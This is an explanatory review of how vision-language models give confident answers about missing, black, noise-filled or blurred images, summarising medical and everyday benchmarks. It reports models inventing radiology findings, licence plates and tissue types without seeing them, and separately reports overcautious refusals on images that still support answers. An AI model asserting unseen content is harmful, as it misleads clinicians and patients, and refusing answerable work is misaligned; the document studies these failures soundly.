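# Hallucinated content and confident answers from blank, pure-noise and badly degraded images

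## What a multimodal model receives when an image shows nothing

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes images and text as input and replies in text. The general assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are VLMs, and researchers have built specialised ones for reading medical scans. Occasionally an image doesn't contain the answer to a question because it is black, full of noise, too blurred or missing, but a VLM will often answer anyway.

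Suppose a doctor asks a VLM whether a chest X-ray looks abnormal, but the export has failed and the attached file is a plain black rectangle. The right response is that the image is black and shows no chest, with a request to send it again. A fabricated response would be a radiology report, which may describe clear lungs and a heart of normal size, or pneumonia in the right lower lobe, though nothing in the file supports either. The normal report is arguably worse, because a doctor who receives one is unlikely to order another X-ray.

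In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) took 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors, all of which need an image, and replaced every picture with the same blank placeholder. One question was about round shadows on a chest X-ray, which were ECG electrodes on the patient's skin. Given only the placeholder, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini still chose "electrodes" and justified the choice by describing the shadows as "regularly distributed" and lying over the skin, not inside the lung. Its explanation included the words "NO IMAGE!" but still went on to give the diagnosis.

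In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) sent an all-black image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model, and asked where the colon was most prominent. The model as released placed the colon in the upper right quadrant. After they trained it on blank and mismatched images, it replied that it could not answer because the image was blank.

### From pixels to words

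Most VLMs join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder resizes the picture and cuts it into square patches. In one widely used encoder, the resized picture is 336 × 336 pixels and each patch is 14 × 14, which makes 576 patches. Each patch is a list of 588 numbers (196 pixels with three colour values each). The encoder multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector, adds a second vector that marks the patch's position, and passes all 576 vectors through a stack of layers that combine information across patches. A small network called the projector then converts the results into vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors.

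The language model receives one long sequence, made up of the image vectors and the vectors for the question. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a text on VLMs, gives the task as p(**a** | I, **q**), the probability of an answer **a** given an image I and a question **q**. Written out token by token, this is

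p(**a** | I, **q**) = p(a₁ | I, **q**) × p(a₂ | a₁, I, **q**) × p(a₃ | a₁, a₂, I, **q**) × …

Every token after the first depends on the tokens before it as well as on the image. Once a reply has begun "The lungs are", the word "clear" is a likely continuation even without information from the image, because it fits both the grammar and the medical context.

A black frame goes through all of these steps. Its patches hold identical numbers, but the encoder rescales pixel values before the first layer and adds the position vectors, so its output is not a row of zeros. The language model gets 576 vectors, as many as it would get for a real radiograph, but with different values. That difference does reach the language model. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of nine open-weight VLMs, and at the best layer these classifiers told a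 black frame from the original picture at least 99% of the time. This result does not establish whether the difference changes the model's answer.

When the image is missing, the encoder never runs. The language model receives only the question, so the formula reduces to p(**a** | **q**). The model still produces a next token, as it does for any input. It generates a reply such as "I don't see an image" in the same way, and only if that reply is more probable than the start of a description.

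Not every VLM puts image and text in one sequence. Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision keeps the image vectors outside the text sequence and uses extra layers to let the text draw on them. In both designs, a black frame supplies image vectors and a missing image supplies none. Software that counts attachments can therefore catch a missing image before the model runs, but it will pass a black frame because the file is valid.

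### Missing, null and degraded images

When there is a *missing image*, the model receives a question about an image but no image. This can happen without any mistake by the user. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) lists a failed upload, an image omitted by a programming interface, and an image lost in a longer chain of automated steps. A *null image* is a file that shows no scene, only a black, white or grey frame or random noise. Hong and Quan used a black picture the size of the original and noise whose pixel values scatter around mid-grey. A *degraded image* is a real picture damaged by blur, noise, darkness or compression.

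Researchers also test with an *unrelated image*, an undamaged picture of the wrong thing. In practice, this happens when a hospital system sends the wrong patient's scan or a program uses an old screenshot.

Results from one kind of input do not carry over to another. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked several models 1,852 yes-or-no questions about chest findings, then repeated the questions with the X-ray removed, replaced by a noise image, or replaced by a photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model from Google, declined every question when there was no image. It declined 1,599 when given the cat, nearly always saying that the image showed no chest, but only 840 when given noise, answering "No" to the rest. Gemma would therefore have had a perfect record on a test that only removed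 the X-ray. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "Yes" in every condition. The researchers used only one noise image and one cat photograph, so the exact counts may depend on those two files.

Gemma's "No" commits to an answer, even though it can look like caution. To *commit* is to give a definite answer about the content of the image, and "no, there is no collapsed lung" is as definite as "yes". Noise supports neither answer. To *decline* is to withhold the answer and report that the image is missing, empty or insufficient. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was given a blank placeholder instead of an endoscopy picture, it replied with an apology that it could deduce nothing from the image provided. Felizzi and colleagues rightly treat that as the safe outcome, even though the model loses a mark on the exam.

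For missing and null images, declining to answer is nearly always correct, though a black frame does support an answer to "what colour is this picture?" Degraded images are harder because whether to decline depends on the question as much as on the picture. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so large features survive it. In a heavily blurred street photograph, a bright sky stays bright, and you can still tell whether it was day or night. But the strokes of a licence plate's characters may be only two or three pixels wide, and averaging merges them with the background. With enough blur, a plate with an 8 and a plate with a 3 produce the same grey smudge.

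A detail is *unrecoverable* when no observer, human or machine, could determine it from the image, because different scenes that call for different answers would have produced the same picture. An observer may still have reasons to prefer one guess, but those reasons come from outside the image. Because the same picture can warrant a firm answer to one question and a refusal to another, it makes little sense to label a photograph "readable" or "unreadable" once and for all.

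The opposite error is *false abstention*, declining to answer when the image does support an answer. A model that declined everything would never invent a finding, but it would be useless. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images, one of the models they had trained to decline did so 75% of the time, up from 22%. Some of the extra refusals must be right, since blur destroys detail, but others are presumably false abstentions on questions a blurred image can still answer, such as whether it is day or night. The overall rate doesn't distinguish the two; that would require judging, for each question, what the blurred image still shows.

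### Mirages, hallucinations and lucky guesses

If the image contributes nothing, the model can only draw on the question and its training. What it expects the answer to be from these alone is its *language prior*, written p(**a** | **q**) in the notation above. People have priors too. Someone who hears "what colour is the banana?" expects "yellow" before looking, and is usually right. A prior becomes a problem when a model presents the expected answer as an observation.

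Asadi and colleagues use the term *mirage* for a description of visual input that was never there, given without expressing any uncertainty or admitting an assumption. In their plainest example, OpenAI's GPT-5 received a request to interpret a chest X-ray, but no image was attached. It returned a report in the standard format, with findings for the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reported the text of a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", without having been given a photograph. Ahmed and colleagues extend the term to blank and unrelated images that a model treats as the evidence it was asked about. This wider sense is more useful because a report on a black frame misleads its reader in the same way.

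In an ordinary *hallucination*, unlike a mirage, the model has a valid image and adds something false to it. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested six leading VLMs on chest X-rays and found that five reported disease on a normal film. A radiologist could compare such a report with the film and strike out the invented finding. A mirage can't be checked this way because there is no film, and its false details matter less than the false premise that the model had an X-ray to describe.

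A mirage can be correct. Felizzi and colleagues report two cases in which Gemini 2.0 Flash received blank placeholders in place of the scans. Asked in which plane a scan of the lower spine had been taken, the model described vertebrae stacked in side view and chose the right plane. Asked to identify two types of brain scan, it described dark fluid in one and a bright signal in the other, and got the second type wrong. The spine answer was correct, but as a report of what was in the file it is as worthless as the brain answer.

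The first of those answers is both a mirage and a lucky guess, but a model can also make a lucky guess about a real image. LLaVA-Med-7B says "Yes" to every question, so it is right about every real X-ray on which the finding is present, even though its answer does not depend on the picture. These correct answers are not mirages, because the model has not invented an image. This can't be detected from accuracy alone, so many experiments in this field swap or remove the image and check whether the answer changes.

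An answer given without an image is not always a mirage. A model may say that the picture is missing but that the case history points to one diagnosis, which tells the reader that the diagnosis is a guess. Some cases are harder to classify. Felizzi and colleagues credit GPT-4o with sound inference from text for identifying a harmless skin growth without its photographs. That seems generous, because the model's explanation cited details visible under a skin microscope that are not in the case history as they summarise it. Asadi and colleagues count a response as a mirage only if it neither mentions a missing image nor expresses doubt. By that test, the words "NO IMAGE!" would probably exempt GPT-5-mini's response in the electrode case, even though the model invented shadows.

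### Two precedents

Image models gave confident answers about meaningless pictures before VLMs existed. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) studied image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes and give each class a probability. They began with random pixels, made small random changes, and kept whichever version raised the network's score for a given class. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced static-like patterns that the network classed as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. The network's probabilities had to add up to one across its list of classes, which had no entry for "none of these".

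When the digit network was retrained with the fooling patterns as a separate class, a new search still found patterns that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

This study established that high confidence does not require a recognisable object. It is often taken to show more, but it did not establish that a random grey frame will usually produce high confidence. The study searched for patterns that the network classified confidently, whereas current VLM tests use ordinary, untuned noise. On a larger network, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, changing pixels one by one gave a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 classes passed 99%. A method that generated regular shapes and textures reached a median of 88.11%.

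The second precedent is closer to the present problem. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, introduced the task of visual question answering with about 250,000 images and 760,000 free-form questions. Models soon scored reasonably well, but Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, showed that many answers could be guessed from the question alone. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest scored 87%. Part of the reason was that people wrote the questions while looking at the images, and people rarely ask about an object, such as a clock tower, unless it is there.

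A model that received only the question reached 48.2% accuracy on this dataset, compared with 60.4% for the best model that also received images. In response, Goyal and colleagues built pairs of images by showing workers a question, its image and 24 similar images, and asking them to pick one for which the answer was different. A model that ignores the images cannot answer correctly for both images in a pair. The best model, trained on the old data, fell to 54.2% on the new set, and rose to 59.1% after training on the full set of pairs.

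For this repair, workers could choose only images on which the question still made sense, so a question about what a woman was doing needed a picture with a woman in it. Every question therefore had an answer for both images in its pair. The new data encouraged models to use the picture when choosing between answers, but it included no examples where a model should withhold one.

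## How often models answer about missing, blank and pure-noise images

In March 2026 Asadi and colleagues published Phantom-0, a test of 200 open-ended questions about images that are never supplied, so the only right response is to withhold an answer. The test has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs, tissue slides, birds, circuit diagrams, paintings and handwriting. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question without a system prompt (the standing instructions that developers usually put before a user's message) and without any hint that something was missing. If a question also made sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

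GPT-5 then read each reply as judge, and the rate follows from its verdicts:

mirage rate = 100% − share of replies that mention a missing image or express uncertainty

A model that admits to having no picture, or hedges, on 70 of the 200 questions gets a rate of 65%.

All the frontier models in the test averaged more than 60% across the categories. They included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and variants that reason for longer or shorter before replying. With 200 questions, chance can move a rate near 60% by about seven points in either direction, so small gaps between models mean little, but the general level is clear.

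The replies are specific, and they contradict each other. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with the correct textbook features for that tissue. Asked which celestial object an image showed, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars and its polar ice cap, GPT-4.1 described the rings of Saturn, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro also reported exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. These disagreements make it unlikely that the models were drawing on a familiar test picture from their training data.

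These rates come from tests through developers' programming interfaces. Asadi and colleagues report that the same models pointed out the missing image more often in consumer chat products, but give no rate. They suspect that the companies have added safeguards there. The 60% figure is therefore a better guide to how often a model invents a description when software loses the image and passes on the question than when someone forgets to attach a photo in a chat window. Even for such software, the figure may be too low, since some common instructions raise the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of the models.

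In a similar experiment on newer models, Ahmed and colleagues removed the images from 4,751 questions in ten existing test sets and sent the text to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two open-weight models. Averaged over the five models and all the questions, about 61% of replies gave an answer without acknowledging the missing image, 23% declined, and 16% were empty.

Nearly all the empty replies came from GPT-5.5, which returned nothing for 79% of the questions without the image and 38% with it. The researchers had capped most models' replies at 128 tokens, and a model that reasons first may have used up that limit before answering, so the experiment is weak evidence about GPT-5.5. The results for the other four models are more informative. GPT-5.5 can have answered at most 21% of the questions, so the others must have averaged roughly 70% or more. Nearly half the questions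 were multiple choice, though, and choosing an option without seeing the image is a less serious fault than describing a tumour.

### Is the model only playing along?

A model that answers a question about a missing image may, on a charitable reading, be following the user's assumption that the image is there. If someone asks what fracture an X-ray shows but attaches no X-ray, the model may answer much as a student might attempt an exam question whose figure failed to print. On this reading, Phantom-0 measures how readily a model accepts a false premise and has little to do with vision.

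This objection has some merit, since no picture reached the model for it to misread. It explains the replies but does not excuse them. A student who guesses at a missing figure would normally say so, but some of the invented transcriptions open with "Based on the image provided" and give the reader no sign that the model is only pretending to have seen an image.

A null image is a better test of the objection, because the user has attached a file that the model can describe accurately. If a model says an all-black image contains fruit, it can't be compensating for a missing attachment.

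### Black frames and noise

Hong and Quan asked nine open-weight models 1,000 questions about everyday photographs. Of these, 350 were about whether an object was present, 250 were about positions, 250 needed outside knowledge and 150 involved counting. Each model received every question with the original photograph, with a black frame and with noise. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, then judged whether each reply to a black frame or noise asserted invented content or refused. All figures in the table are percentages.

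| Model | Correct with the real image | Commits on a black frame | Commits on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5 | 40.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1 | 45.8 | 67.9 |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3 | 99.4 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 69.9 | 45.8 | 57.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 69.0 | 76.6 | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.1 | 14.2 | 17.6 |
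| Pixtral-12B | 66.9 | 91.0 | 52.3 |

The models differ so much in how often they answer that an average over them would be meaningless. Their accuracy on real photographs hardly differs and is a poor guide to the other columns. Molmo2-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are within a point of each other in accuracy on real images, but Molmo2 answered almost every question about a black frame, while Qwen2.5 answered fewer than half. LLaVA-NeXT-7B is less accurate than both and answered far less often.

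In one published example, the model was shown a black frame and asked where some pieces of fruit had probably been bought. It answered that they came from a grocery store, "as indicated by the presence of a grocery bag". When shown noise instead, it said the bag contained bananas, apples and oranges.

The charitable reading is therefore much weaker for Molmo2, Pixtral and Phi-3.5. It is still possible, because the question about the fruit presupposes fruit, and a model might follow the question even when the picture contradicts it. Replies alone can't show whether a model detected the empty frame but followed the question anyway, or never detected it, so telling these apart requires measurements inside the model.

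In the chest X-ray experiment by Lotfinia and colleagues, Gemma-4-26B did worse with noise than with no image, so a missing image does not always give the worst result.

Black frames and noise also produce different results. Six of the nine models committed less often on noise than on black, and three committed more often. Pixtral fell from 91% to 52%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 46% to 68%. Hong and Quan note that the two rates correlate (r = 0.37, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and conclude that their findings are not an artefact of the black frame. That seems fair for the broad finding that many models invent content, but with a correlation this weak, the choice of null image could easily change the result for any single model.

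Ahmed and colleagues also compared blank and noise images on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found almost no difference in how often the model answered. On 500 questions, it answered 72.6% of the time with a black frame, 73.2% with white, 73.6% with noise and 74.6% with grey, differences well within sampling error. Hong and Quan, however, measured a 22-point gap between black and noise on the same model. The two teams used different questions and judges, so the near-equality may not hold elsewhere, and the result of a test that uses only one null image may depend on which image was chosen.

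Ahmed and colleagues' main experiment tested ten open-weight models before any extra training. Each model received 1,000 questions from ten fields, including radiology, pathology, documents and video. It saw every question with a black frame, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from another field. Pooled across these three conditions, the mirage rate ranged from 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 88.2% for Idefics3-8B. On black frames alone, it ranged from 47.6% for a LLaVA-NeXT model to 97.6% for Idefics3-8B.

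Nine of the ten models had a higher mirage rate on the black frame than on either kind of wrong image. For Gemma-3-12B, the rates were 95% on black frames, 50% on wrong images from the same field and 36% on wrong images from another field. The scoring may partly explain this, because a wrong image gives the model something real to describe, and a reply that describes what the image actually shows does not count as a mirage.

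*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mirage rates, between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples. The samples include unrelated images as well as blank and noise ones, so these rates are not for empty frames alone. Three of the four authors also worked on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, so the paper is weak independent confirmation of that study.

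### Larger and newer models

Larger models in the Qwen2.5-VL family do better. Ahmed and colleagues measured pooled rates of 45.0%, 38.6% and 28.1% at 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Hong and Quan found that between the smallest and largest of these models, the rate fell only slightly on black frames, from 45.8% to 40.4%, but sharply on noise, from 67.9% to 9.4%.

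Llama-3.2-Vision moved in the opposite direction, with its black-frame rate rising from 45.8% at 11 billion parameters to 76.4% at 90 billion. Hong and Quan ran compressed versions of the largest Qwen2.5 and Llama models to fit them on their hardware, so size was not quite the only difference. Even so, because the two families moved in opposite directions, these results give no reason to expect that scale will solve the problem or make it worse.

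Hong and Quan conclude that larger models of the same generation fabricate more often in both the Llama and Qwen families. Their black-frame rates support this for Llama but not for Qwen2.5, where the overall rate fell as the models got larger. The rate that rose in Qwen2.5 was for a narrower category, defined with scores taken from inside the model, that covers only some of the invented answers.

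The difference between generations looks much larger. Qwen3-VL-8B gave a definite answer for 4.7% of black frames, compared with 45.8% for the similarly sized Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Hong and Quan suspect the drop comes from changes to the later stages of training, in which a model learns how to respond to users, but they can't separate this from other changes between the two releases with their data.

It is too early to say that newer models have fixed the problem, though. Ahmed and colleagues found a pooled rate of 37.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B, only eight percentage points below Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The improvement may look small because two thirds of the images behind that figure are wrong images rather than black frames.

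Hong and Quan also showed each model an unrelated photograph and measured how often it asserted objects that the question implied but the photograph did not contain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 15.1% of the time, Qwen3-VL-8B 12.2%, and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B 14.3%. The newer Qwen3-VL generation therefore improved about tenfold on black frames but barely improved on unrelated photographs. Perhaps it learned to recognise an empty image without learning to check whether an image supports the question.

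Commercial models show even less sign of steady progress. Asadi and colleagues observed that the newest version of a model sometimes had a higher mirage rate on Phantom-0 than older versions.

### Why the same model gets different rates

On black frames, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision has a rate of 46% in one study and 86% in the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has rates of 46% and 74%, while Pixtral-12B's are similar, at 91% and 88%. A difference in leniency between the studies can't alone explain the gaps, because Pixtral's rate would have shifted too. Both studies used black frames, so the choice of null image doesn't explain the gaps either, although it can in other comparisons.

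The questions probably explain much of the difference. Hong and Quan asked about everyday photographs, whereas Ahmed and colleagues drew heavily on medical and academic exams. In the missing-image experiment on five models, the models and the judge stayed the same while the questions changed. The models answered 33% of questions about text in photographs, such as the wording of a sign, and explicitly declined 49%. They answered 86% of multiple-choice questions about microscope images and almost never declined. A list of options encourages a model to choose one, and general knowledge may favour one of them, but it can't supply the words on a particular sign. The instructions also matter. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly roughly doubled its pooled rate.

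In all three studies, a language model judges which replies count as mirages, so its mistakes affect the reported rate. Ahmed and colleagues compared two judges with human annotators on 420 replies from an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and four trained versions of it. Two annotators labeled the replies without knowing which version wrote each one or how the judges had labeled it, and a third settled disagreements.

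One judge used the instructions from Phantom-0, with GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-5, and received only the reply. The other, GPT-5.5, also received the question and a caption of the image that the model had seen. Both flagged about 96% of the replies that people called mirages, but people agreed with only 48% of the reply-only judge's flags and 60% of those from the judge with captions. For the untrained model, the estimated mirage rate was 39% based on people's labels, 45% based on the judge with captions and 74% based on the reply-only judge.

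Most of this error comes from wrong images, which Phantom-0 doesn't include, so it counts less against Phantom-0 than it seems to. Under the Phantom-0 instructions, the judge looks for a statement that the image is missing or invisible, or that the model needs one. A reply saying that the picture shows a wine label and not a street sign contains no such statement, so the judge tends to call it a mirage. On black frames, both judges agreed well with the annotators. The annotators also mostly agreed with each other on these frames, differing on 13 of 140 replies, compared with 46 of 140 for wrong images from the same field.

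The reply-only judge still mislabels some replies to black frames. Asked what had been added to a sign, the model replied that the image was completely black, but the judge labelled the reply a mirage, apparently because it went on to discuss an empty placeholder for a sign. Of the 136 black-frame replies that the other judge marked as acknowledging the problem, the reply-only judge labelled 33 as mirages.

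Phantom-0 has its own scoring problems, which could make its count too low or too high. It doesn't count a reply that invents heart muscle but adds that the model isn't certain. Applied literally, its rule would count an empty reply, because the reply doesn't mention that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues don't report checking their GPT-5 judge against human readers, so it is hard to say which error is larger.

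Hong and Quan checked 200 of their judge's decisions and found about 95% of them correct. Errors at that rate hardly affect the gap between Pixtral at 91% and LLaVA-NeXT at 14%, but a few dozen wrong labels could create or erase the gap between Qwen3-VL-8B at 4.7% and Qwen3-VL-32B at 1.1%.

Even a perfect judge needs a rule for scoring "no" answers. In one example from Hong and Quan, a model was shown a black frame and asked whether there were skis in the image, and it replied that there were none. This is true of the file, but the person asking wants to know about a photographed scene, and the reply suggests that the model has looked at one. Hong and Quan count the reply as committing to an answer, which seems right.

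They are more lenient when the reply also gives the reason, so "No, there are no skis; the image is completely black" generally passes as a refusal. Their human annotators, who coded only the form of the answer, classed about two thirds of a small sample of refusals as definite answers, and most of these were replies of this kind. A stricter rule would therefore raise some of the low rates in the table, but the treatment of "no" is unlikely to explain the high ones. On the 350 questions about whether an object was present, where "no" is a natural reply, the models committed to an answer 43.8% of the time on average, slightly less than on the other kinds of question.

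Some questions can also be answered without a picture. One question in the set was what the company Fidelity specialises in. The model correctly described a financial firm when given the original photograph, and gave much the same answer for a black frame, noise and an unrelated picture. This counts as committing, just like the invented grocery bag, even though the answer about Fidelity is true. Hong and Quan acknowledge the problem, but their rates don't separate such answers from invented ones.

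A scoring rule can greatly affect results, as Hong and Quan's correction to their own paper shows. Earlier versions assumed that anything a model said about a black frame was invented, so they counted 4,299 refusals as fabricated answers. They recorded Qwen3-VL-32B as fabricating answers on 98.9% of questions, although it had done so on 1.1%. The correction reduced the share of fabricated answers across all nine models from 75.9% to 28.1%. The rates in the table above did not change, but work that cites the earlier versions may still contain the old figures.

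Papers use the word "mirage" for different events. *Mirage Probes* (2026) applies it to replies given when the correct image is present. It assigns the label by comparing a model's replies with and without the image, because the reply with the image doesn't show on its own whether the model relied on the picture. A rate based on this definition describes how models treat valid images, so it can't be compared with how often they answer about a black frame.

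## What models report from blurred, noisy and unreadable images

If a VLM describes a scene in a black frame, it has invented the whole description. Its description of a degraded image may be partly right, and the invented part tends to fit whatever is still visible.

*Know What You do not Know* (2025) studies how VLMs rate their own certainty about damaged pictures. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude to name the place in a photograph of the Togetsukyo bridge in Kyoto, then blurred the photograph in five steps and repeated the question. For the clear version, Claude named the bridge correctly, citing its wooden structure and the mountains behind it. For one of the blurred versions, it cited the mountains and a body of water "which appears to be a lake", and named Lake Como in Italy with a stated confidence of 75%.

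The description no longer mentioned the bridge, which had identified the place. Mountains and water are large enough to stay visible in a blurred image, and Lake Como is a famous place that has both. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) deliberately applies a blur with a radius of 30 to remove fine detail while keeping the image's overall structure.

This kind of error is harder to notice than an invention from a blank frame. Anyone who opens a black file can see that it shows no lake, but someone who compares the blurred photograph with Claude's answer will find mountains and water in both, and nothing in the picture that rules out Italy.

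At other levels of blur, Claude's answers became more general. The researchers mention these alongside the wrong answers, as cases where the model should have refused. That seems too strict, because "somewhere with mountains and water" would be true and would show how much of the picture is still recognizable. When OpenAI's GPT-4V was given a photograph of sheep with increasing noise, it answered correctly at first, then gave confused answers, and finally replied that the image was too distorted to make out. These are single examples from older models, with different pictures and types of damage, so they can't show which model is more cautious in its answers.

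Some reliance on expectation is reasonable when a picture is poor. An ideal observer would weigh two answers like this:

odds after seeing the image = odds from the question alone × how strongly the image favours one answer

Suppose a banana is nine times as likely to be yellow as green. A clear photograph of a green banana might favour green by 1,000 to 1, which easily outweighs the 9 to 1 odds on yellow. A very dark photograph of the same banana might favour green by only 3 to 1. Yellow would then still be three times as likely as green, so it would be the better guess even though this banana is green.

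### Declining as the damage increases

A careful model would decline to answer more often as the picture got worse. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by applying three strengths of blur to the valid images for 500 questions. They compared the released Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a version trained to decline, which has an adapter (a small set of added weights). The trained version's rate of declining rose from 22% to 75% as the blur increased. All figures are percentages of the 500 questions, and σ is the width of the blur.

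| Blur | Released model declines | Released model correct | Trained model declines | Trained model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 45.4 | 22.2 | 50.6 |
| σ = 2 | 8.6 | 42.6 | 26.8 | 46.6 |
| σ = 4 | 13.0 | 36.4 | 43.8 | 36.2 |
| σ = 8 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 74.8 | 14.8 |

The released model declined to answer more often under heavy blur, but it still answered nearly three quarters of the questions. Assuming no reply was counted as both a refusal and a correct answer, about half of its answers were right on clear images and about a third at the strongest blur. For the trained model, the share of answers that were right fell only from 65% to 59%. An answer about a badly blurred image is therefore much more likely to be right if it comes from the trained model.

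One drawback is that the trained model gave fewer correct answers at the strongest blur, 14.8% against the released model's 23.4%, though some of the lost answers were presumably lucky guesses. The adapter was trained on black frames and wrong pictures but no deliberately blurred ones, so its tendency to decline extended to a kind of damage not included in its training. It also extended to covered images. With 75% of the picture hidden, the trained model declined 75.6% of the time and the released model 25.8%.

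These percentages are rough because they come from one training run and because different judges scored refusals and correct answers. Ahmed and colleagues rely only on the rise in refusals, not on the exact level.

### Medical images from clear to black

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, increased the damage in much finer steps. They tested MedGemma, a small medical VLM from Google, on retinal photographs, close-up photographs of skin lesions, and yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Every question was multiple choice, and the last option was for the model to choose if it could not answer with confidence.

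The study used only images that MedGemma had classified correctly, and with little uncertainty, when the picture was clear. This left 256 retinal photographs, 346 skin photographs and 128 radiology questions. The researchers then added noise or blur at 13 increasing levels and used a black frame as level 14. Because the model had started with a perfect score, every later error came from the damage.

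Each cell shows the percentage of answers that were correct, wrong and declined, in that order.

| Images and damage | Level 4 | Level 7 | Level 10 | Black frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, noise | 27 / 38 / 35 | 5 / 18 / 77 | 4 / 7 / 89 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Retina, blur | 93 / 2 / 5 | 7 / 9 / 84 | 0 / 2 / 98 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Skin, noise | 29 / 71 / 0 | 23 / 77 / 0 | 18 / 82 / 0 | 18 / 82 / 0 |
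| Skin, blur | 72 / 28 / 0 | 19 / 80 / 1 | 17 / 81 / 2 | 18 / 82 / 0 |
| Radiology, noise | 95 / 5 / 0 | 77 / 17 / 6 | 48 / 30 / 21 | 63 / 25 / 12 |
| Radiology, blur | 100 / 0 / 0 | 67 / 20 / 13 | 33 / 24 / 43 | 63 / 25 / 12 |

The level numbers only rank the damage, so level 4 noise and level 4 blur are not equally severe. Hao and Floresca also damaged each picture at its original size, before the model resized it, so comparisons between the three sets are approximate.

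MedGemma almost never declined to answer on skin photographs. It answered "actinic keratosis", a rough patch caused by sun damage, for all 346 black frames. Its 18% accuracy on these frames comes entirely from the 64 cases in which the original photograph showed that condition.

The retinal results look far better, with refusals rising steadily to 100%, but moderate damage still led to more wrong answers than severe damage. Under noise, 38% of the answers were wrong at level 4, compared with 7% at level 10. The model gave at least one wrong grade to 158 of the 256 photographs before it settled on declining, and went from the correct grade to declining without a wrong grade on 86. A hospital that tested only black frames would conclude that the model was safe and miss the damage levels at which it makes most of its mistakes.

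The refusals also depended on the order of the options. When Hao and Floresca reversed the order, putting the option to decline first, MedGemma declined none of the black retinal frames and only 17% of the photographs at blur level 7, down from 84%. With that option in the middle, it declined 91% of the photographs at that level but again none of the black frames. A model that recognised the lack of evidence should decline wherever the option appears, so the steady rise in the table doesn't show that MedGemma recognised it.

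On radiology questions, MedGemma declined to answer 43% of the time at blur level 10 but only 12% on a black frame, while its accuracy rose from 33% to 63%. The black frame contains no information about any patient, so the higher accuracy must come from the questions and the model's default answers. A change in accuracy alone would therefore be a poor guide to how much information a model can still get from an image.

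Hao and Floresca summarise their results with a "mirage rate" of 16% to 100%, but their definition differs from the usual one. They find the first level of degradation at which the share of confident, correct answers falls to what a model could score by always giving the most common answer. They then count every reply at that level that doesn't decline to answer as a mirage, even if it is right. For radiology, 67% of the replies at that level were correct, when a constant answer would have scored 50%, so many of them were probably still based on the image. The rate also depends heavily on how the most common answer is determined. One reasonable alternative raises the rate for blurred retinal photographs from 16% to 72%. Hao and Floresca acknowledge both points. The raw shares in the table are easier to interpret.

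Hao and Floresca had hoped to follow two more models, but neither got enough clear images right. LLaVA-Med gave the same answer letter for nearly every picture in a set. Ovis2.5-2B declined to answer for all 2,930 clear retinal photographs, which would make it look perfectly cautious in a test that used only damaged ones. The detailed results therefore describe a single small model. For broader evidence, they cite MedQ-Deg, a 2026 test of 40 medical VLMs, in which accuracy fell sharply on damaged images while confidence stayed high. That test didn't give the models a way to decline.

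### Does noise push answers towards familiar objects?

In 2023, Leng and colleagues reported that adding noise to an image pushed a model's answers towards objects common in its training data. They argued that noise weakens the visual evidence, so the model relies more on its language prior. They used this effect in visual contrastive decoding. *DAMRO* (2024) describes the method as treating the noisy image as a negative example and subtracting the language model's prior from the answer. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) also describes the noisy images as a source of more hallucinated content.

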